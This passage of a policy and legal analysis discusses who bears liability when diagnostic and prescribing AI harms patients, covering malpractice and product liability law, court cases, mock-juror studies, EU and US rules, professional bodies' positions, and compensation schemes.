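The objection is strongest for reading scans, where there is usually a correct answer. Parsons and Rodman's argument mainly concerns what happens after the scan is read. If the software had found the man's tumour, someone would still have had to help him decide between surgery, with its risks at his age, and waiting for another scan. The right choice would have depended partly on what he feared and what he hoped to do with the coming years. A system given his values might recommend a sensible option, but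 he would still have good reason to want a physician who had thought about his case and would see him again if things went badly.

If a hospital lets software read scans alone, it could make a named medical director accountable for the risk and give them the authority to suspend the system. The director would not have reasoned about this man's scan, so would not own that decision in Parsons and Rodman's sense. But the director would have reasoned about how many cancers the software was likely to miss and whether that was acceptable, and could lose the job over a bad judgement. The man could ask the director why the hospital trusted the software, and the director could change how the next patient's scan is read.

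## How law and professional rules assign liability

The man whose lung tumour went unnoticed could sue the radiologist, the hospital or the developer, and he would have to prove something different against each. Legal liability need not match moral blame, since a company that took all reasonable care may owe him compensation while a careless radiologist may owe him nothing.

### Malpractice and product liability

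Malpractice is negligence by a professional. To win a claim over a missed tumour, a patient must show that the radiologist's reading fell below the standard of care and that this caused the patient's injury. Approving a scan after twenty seconds probably falls below the standard, but the claim fails if a careful radiologist would also have missed the tumour.

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. It can also be negligent itself, for example by allowing three minutes for a nine-minute task or by never testing the software on its own patients. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a technology company's blog post, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside test, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The FDA had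 not cleared it, so only the hospitals were in a position to check it.

In many countries, product liability law requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. But an imperfect product is not necessarily defective. A patient whose tumour the software missed would have to show more than the missed diagnosis, for example that a safer design was feasible or that the developer failed to warn of a known weakness.

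In the United States, developers also have defences that physicians lack. Courts have often doubted that software is a product. The maker of a medical product can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the physician, who is then supposed to tell the patient what matters. That defence makes little sense for an app that prescribes by itself, because there is no physician to warn.

### Why the law rewards caution

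*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, by the American legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), sets out the ways a physician can respond to an AI's advice. For example, suppose the usual dose of anticoagulant for the woman with atrial fibrillation is 10 mg, and the software recommends either that or an unusual 5 mg. The physician either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and a wrong dose always injures her.

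| Software's advice | Advice is | Physician | Patient | Physician probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Right | Follows | Unharmed | No |
| Usual dose | Right | Rejects | Injured | Yes |
| Usual dose | Wrong | Follows | Injured | No |
| Usual dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No |
| Unusual dose | Right | Follows | Unharmed | No |
| Unusual dose | Right | Rejects | Injured | No |
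| Unusual dose | Wrong | Follows | Injured | Yes |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No |

The physician is liable in two of the eight cases, both of which involve a departure from usual care that left the patient worse off. A physician who always gives the usual 10 mg is never liable, whatever the software recommends. Radiology Business summarises the argument as saying that the safest use of AI is to confirm what physicians already do, which gives up much of AI's potential benefit.

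This caution can harm many patients. Suppose the software recommends the unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A physician who follows it injures 20 patients and may be liable to all of them, while one who ignores it injures 80 and is liable to none. Physicians would then have a legal incentive to make the choice that injures 60 more people.

Courts are more flexible than the table shows. If a trial had shown that the software was right 80% of the time, guidelines would probably change and 5 mg would become the usual dose for such patients. The problem is therefore worst in the years between a system becoming better than usual care and the profession accepting that it is. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues think this area of law changes slowly, so during that period they expect courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before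 they punish physicians for rejecting its advice.

### Whether physicians could have to use the machine

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, existing malpractice law will require their use, without new legislation. The standard of care would change because competent clinicians do not knowingly choose the worse method.

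Doctors who follow professional custom can still be found negligent. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which a simple pressure test can detect. Eye specialists did not routinely test people under 40, and her doctors had followed that custom. The Supreme Court of Washington State still found them negligent because the test was cheap and harmless and could prevent blindness. Other courts have seldom followed the decision.

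Froomkin and colleagues fear that liability rules could push physicians out of diagnosis. If a physician who overrules the machine risks a lawsuit, hospitals will be tempted to save money by using the machine alone. With fewer physicians practising diagnosis, later systems would have fewer independent human diagnoses to learn from, and nobody might notice if the systems' accuracy declined, so a rule meant to make patients safer could make them less safe. Froomkin and colleagues therefore want to change the law so that physicians keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

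Having a physician review every case can lower the accuracy of a very good system. A health service could get much of the benefit of review with less loss of accuracy by having physicians diagnose a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer. This would keep some physicians practised at diagnosis and produce new data for testing the system.

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz doubts that better average accuracy alone can create a duty to use a system. On this view, clinicians have to adopt or rely on a system only if an institution has endorsed it and they know enough about it to judge whether it suits the patient. This limit is sensible because a single physician cannot evaluate every new product. Any eye specialist could have done the pressure test in *Helling* right away, but diagnostic software has to be bought, connected to the records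 and monitored. A duty to use it should therefore fall on hospitals before it falls on their staff.

### What courts have decided

Few legal precedents exist, according to experts interviewed for *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). One case that often comes up, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, concerns software that applied fixed rules. The Supreme Court of Alabama decided it in May 2023, and the opinion is available on Justia.

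After his father died of a heart defect, Joshua Sampson, aged 29, wanted to know whether he had inherited it. He went to a clinic that used a screening programme from the company HeartWise. The clinic ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. The heart ultrasound came back normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died of an inherited heart disease less than three weeks later.

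His widow sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise. The negligence claim against HeartWise failed, largely because the licensing agreement left interpretation, diagnosis and referral to the doctors. She had also not alleged that the programme's rules were wrong or that HeartWise had designed it badly. Her own expert, a cardiologist, said the programme was meant for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29.

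HeartWise, the developer, escaped the negligence claim because its agreement left medical decisions to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes this as the developer escaping liability, but the court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's statements about its programme. A brochure claimed that the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court also revived the negligence claim against the clinic and doctors, on procedural grounds, and sent the case back for trial.

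The decision suggests that a developer can use a contract to make physicians responsible for medical judgement, but may lose that protection if it promises more in its advertising than in the contract. The decision is much less helpful for autonomous systems, because a company that sells a product as a way to do without doctors could hardly argue that they were responsible for the diagnosis.

Courts have not yet ruled on fault in two newer disputes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When medical AI reaches the court* (2026) reports on lawsuits over TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. Two patients had strokes after injuries to the carotid artery, and one alleges that the system showed the surgeon the wrong position. The manufacturer, Acclarent, added AI functions in 2021, and its owner denies that any evidence links them to the injuries. On 21 September 2026,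 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's attempt to keep parts of some documents hidden. The ruling matters because patients often cannot tell whether the AI, the tracking or the surgeon was at fault without seeing how the company tested its product.

The other dispute, *Winters v. OpenAI*, involves no physician. In the case, which McCullough dates to July 2026 in a work of the same name, a former pastor claims that ChatGPT's advice contributed to a nearly fatal blood clot in his lungs. According to Gillespie's *Don't Blame AI for Your Own Medical Problems*, the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay in a recliner and that it practised medicine without a licence. Gillespie replies that ChatGPT constantly tells users to consult a doctor and that Winters was responsible for his own health. The weight given to that warning should depend on the rest of the conversation, because a general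 notice does little to protect a user who has just received specific instructions from the same program.

### What mock jurors decide

Because there have been so few verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the story. One version did not mention AI, while in the others an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

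Participants found against the radiologist more often when the AI had spotted the problem than when it had missed it as well. When the AI had spotted it, 72.9% sided with the patient over the brain bleed and 78.7% over the lung cancer, according to Bettelheim. Many would have done so anyway, so the AI's effect is only the difference between these percentages and those in the other groups. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* adds that participants judged the radiologist less severely when they knew the AI's error rate.

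The software's error rate is a good reason for jurors to judge a radiologist less severely for dismissing a flag that turned out to be correct. Suppose the software flags 100 of every 1,000 head scans, and 10 of those 100 patients have a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a flag will then be right nine times out of ten. A juror who does not know this sees only that the software correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it.

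These results complicate the advice to stick to usual care. In the table of doses, the software's recommendation did not affect the liability of a physician who did what others would do. The mock jurors, however, seem to have expected a careful radiologist to act on a correct warning. A radiologist who fears such jurors will order another scan after every warning, which in the example means 90 needless scans to find 10 bleeds. That may be worthwhile for a brain bleed but not for a harmless-looking spot in the lung.

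Another experiment tested whether the way radiologists work with the software affects how jurors judge them. According to Penn State, mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed even though the AI had correctly marked the scan as abnormal. Bettelheim reports that jurors could be more likely to think the radiologist had met the duty of care if the radiologist double-checked the AI's results. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a medical reason to allow time for a proper reading.

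The participants did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors, and most real claims end before a jury decides them. The participants also knew that the patient had the disease, but real jurors know that too, so hindsight affects trials as much as it affects the experiments. Bettelheim also cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Clinicians' fear of becoming a liability sink therefore has some basis in public opinion.

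### The new European rules

The European Union is about to make it easier to hold developers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which would therefore cover the software that missed the man's tumour.

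Under the new directive, a patient must prove that the software was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. Such proof could be nearly impossible if the software is a black box. A court can therefore order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the software was defective or that the defect caused the damage, once the patient has shown that this is likely. The developer may then try to prove the opposite.

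The directive also covers changes to software after it is sold. A developer remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates that the product needs to stay safe. A substantially modified version counts as a new product, so scan-reading software sold in 2025 and thoroughly retrained in 2027 could come under the new rules.

Developers keep some defences. For example, they can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. National negligence law, rather than the directive, covers a radiologist who hurries or a hospital that understaffs its department. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

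The EU AI Act regulates diagnostic AI before anyone comes to harm. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, as Cognizant explains, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs could show how long a radiologist had a patient's scan open.

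Much diagnostic software is high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its high-risk duties to AI in such devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this date to as late as August 2028, and a month later it proposed leaving the requirements for AI in medical devices largely to medical device law. As of December 2026, hospitals that use diagnostic devices do not yet have to meet the Act's oversight duty.

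The Act does not give patients a claim for compensation, but a breach can help them claim under other laws. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered. A hospital would also find it harder to deny negligence if it assigned oversight to someone without the time or authority to carry it out.

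### American proposals for AI that prescribes

In the United States, the proposed Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs under federal law, provided that the state concerned authorised it and the FDA approved or cleared the system. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It contains no rule on who would compensate a patient for a bad prescription.

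States have moved faster, most visibly Utah with its temporary permissions, but many are instead restricting AI or requiring human oversight. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* cites a count of 115 AI measures that 30 state legislatures passed in 2026, with human oversight in healthcare among the most common subjects. At least five states restricted AI in mental health care that year, generally by reserving therapy for licensed people. California passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians using AI tools keep their independent judgement.

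The federal government could still override such laws, as the Trump administration has urged. KFF considers this less likely with Democrats in control of Congress from January 2027, and some Democrats want to clarify when technology companies are liable for harmful output. The American Medical Association opposes any route to a physician's licence for AI, as the title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* suggests. Licensing would suit AI poorly in any case, because the threat of losing a licence would not deter software.

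### What professional bodies require

German and international bodies keep the decision with physicians. The ethics commission at the German Medical Association held in 2021 that physicians cannot delegate the supervision of AI, but that the whole burden must not fall on individual physicians. The association reaffirmed in 2025 that physicians remain responsible for the decision. In *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, considers the complete replacement of physicians by AI a danger to patients and rejects staff shortages as a justification. The World Medical Association's 2025 statement on AI calls for a physician in the loop.

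The second half of the German commission's position is harder to put into practice than the first, because it protects hurried radiologists only if someone else has a duty to give them enough time. A professional body can impose duties on its members, but not on a hospital company or a software firm.

American medical organisations openly disagree about who should be liable when AI causes harm. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the authorities that license and discipline physicians. Its guidance (FSMB, 2024) emphasises human accountability and, as quoted by JD Supra, holds that the physician is ultimately responsible for using AI and should answer for any harm. How far a board should go depends on the context, with administrative software considered low-risk and clinical decision support high-risk. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association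 (AMA), objected in Law360 that the federation wanted to make physicians solely liable, whereas the AMA believes in shared liability. The federation began work on new recommendations in October 2026.

The AMA has favoured a different principle for years. According to Nashville Medical News, it wants liability to rest with whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. It also says that anyone who mandates the use of AI should bear the resulting liability, and that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis. Its October 2026 framework, summarised in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, similarly assigns accountability by authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria are close to the philosophers' conditions of control and knowledge.

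In November 2026 the AMA called for new laws based on this principle. Bettelheim reports that it wants the laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, and to require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and publish performance data. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy would protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation.

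The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from both protections. If physicians could not be liable for either following the software or rejecting it, they would have no legal reason to consider whether it was right. The demand is much more reasonable if it leaves physicians liable for carelessness. The radiologist who approved the scan in twenty seconds should still be liable even though the software was also wrong, but a radiologist who overruled the software after a careful reading should not be liable merely because it turned out to be right.

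### Who should pay

Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) consider current liability rules inadequate for both safety and innovation. The remedies they discuss include a different standard of care, insurance, agreements by which one party covers another's losses, and special no-fault compensation schemes. A good arrangement would put pressure on those who can prevent harm, ensure that funds are available for compensation, and give the patient an explanation.

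| Who is liable | What they can prevent | Can they pay? | Will the patient learn what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Errors in single cases, given enough time and information | Yes, through malpractice insurance | About the decision, but rarely about the software |
| Hospital | Poor choice of software, rushed review, missed signs of failure | Usually | About the choice, the staffing and the review |
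| Developer | Errors that affect every patient of a certain kind | A large company can, a start-up perhaps not | Often only if a court orders disclosure |
| No-fault fund | Little, unless contributions rise with the harm caused | Yes, if it collects enough | Only if the fund investigates |

Making the physician liable is simple for patients because they know whom to sue, but it puts most of the pressure on the person with the least influence over the software and the schedule. Developer liability puts pressure on the company that can protect thousands of people with a single correction. But the developer holds the evidence a patient would need, so the European disclosure rules matter more to patients than the principle of liability without fault. Compulsory insurance would allow patients to be compensated even if a start-up went bankrupt after its first serious error. It would also give an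 insurer a reason to test the product before covering it.

The hospital seems the best party to claim against first. It employs or engages the radiologist, has the logs, and has a contract with the developer. A law could let the man claim the full amount from the hospital, which could then recover the developer's share. He would not have to find out first whether the software or the schedule was mainly to blame. Hospitals would probably respond by demanding better contracts and better data from developers, which they are much better placed to do than patients. A small clinic with no bargaining power would need insurance, and some clinics might avoid useful software for fear of claims. When patients use an app directly, no hospital is involved, so the company that runs the app should take the hospital's place.

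Most of these arrangements still require proof of fault, so they leave out the patient of the deferential radiologist, in whose case everyone acted reasonably. No-fault compensation could help such patients. New Zealand compensates people for injuries from treatment regardless of blame, and in return they generally cannot sue for damages. Sweden's patient insurance pays for avoidable injuries. For a missed diagnosis, the test is whether an experienced specialist would have interpreted the visible signs correctly. The man with the cough would qualify, without having to accuse anyone, if such a specialist would have seen his tumour. As software improves, someone will have to decide whether "experienced specialist" should mean a specialist with good software, which would make more injuries count as avoidable.

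A compensation fund need not be prohibitively expensive. Suppose a region performs 100,000 chest scans a year, and the fund pays an average of €200,000 for each of ten missed cancers. The total is €2 million, or €20 per scan. But if every developer pays the same €20, none of them gains by missing fewer cancers. Suppose two developers each read half the scans, and one misses eight of the ten cancers. If each paid for its own misses, the first would pay €32 per scan and the second €8, which would give hospitals a reason to choose the better product.

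With so few payments, part of that difference could be luck, so the fund would have to compare several years. It would also have to investigate each case to find out whose software had failed. It could then tell the patient what it found, information that often stays confidential when a lawsuit is settled.
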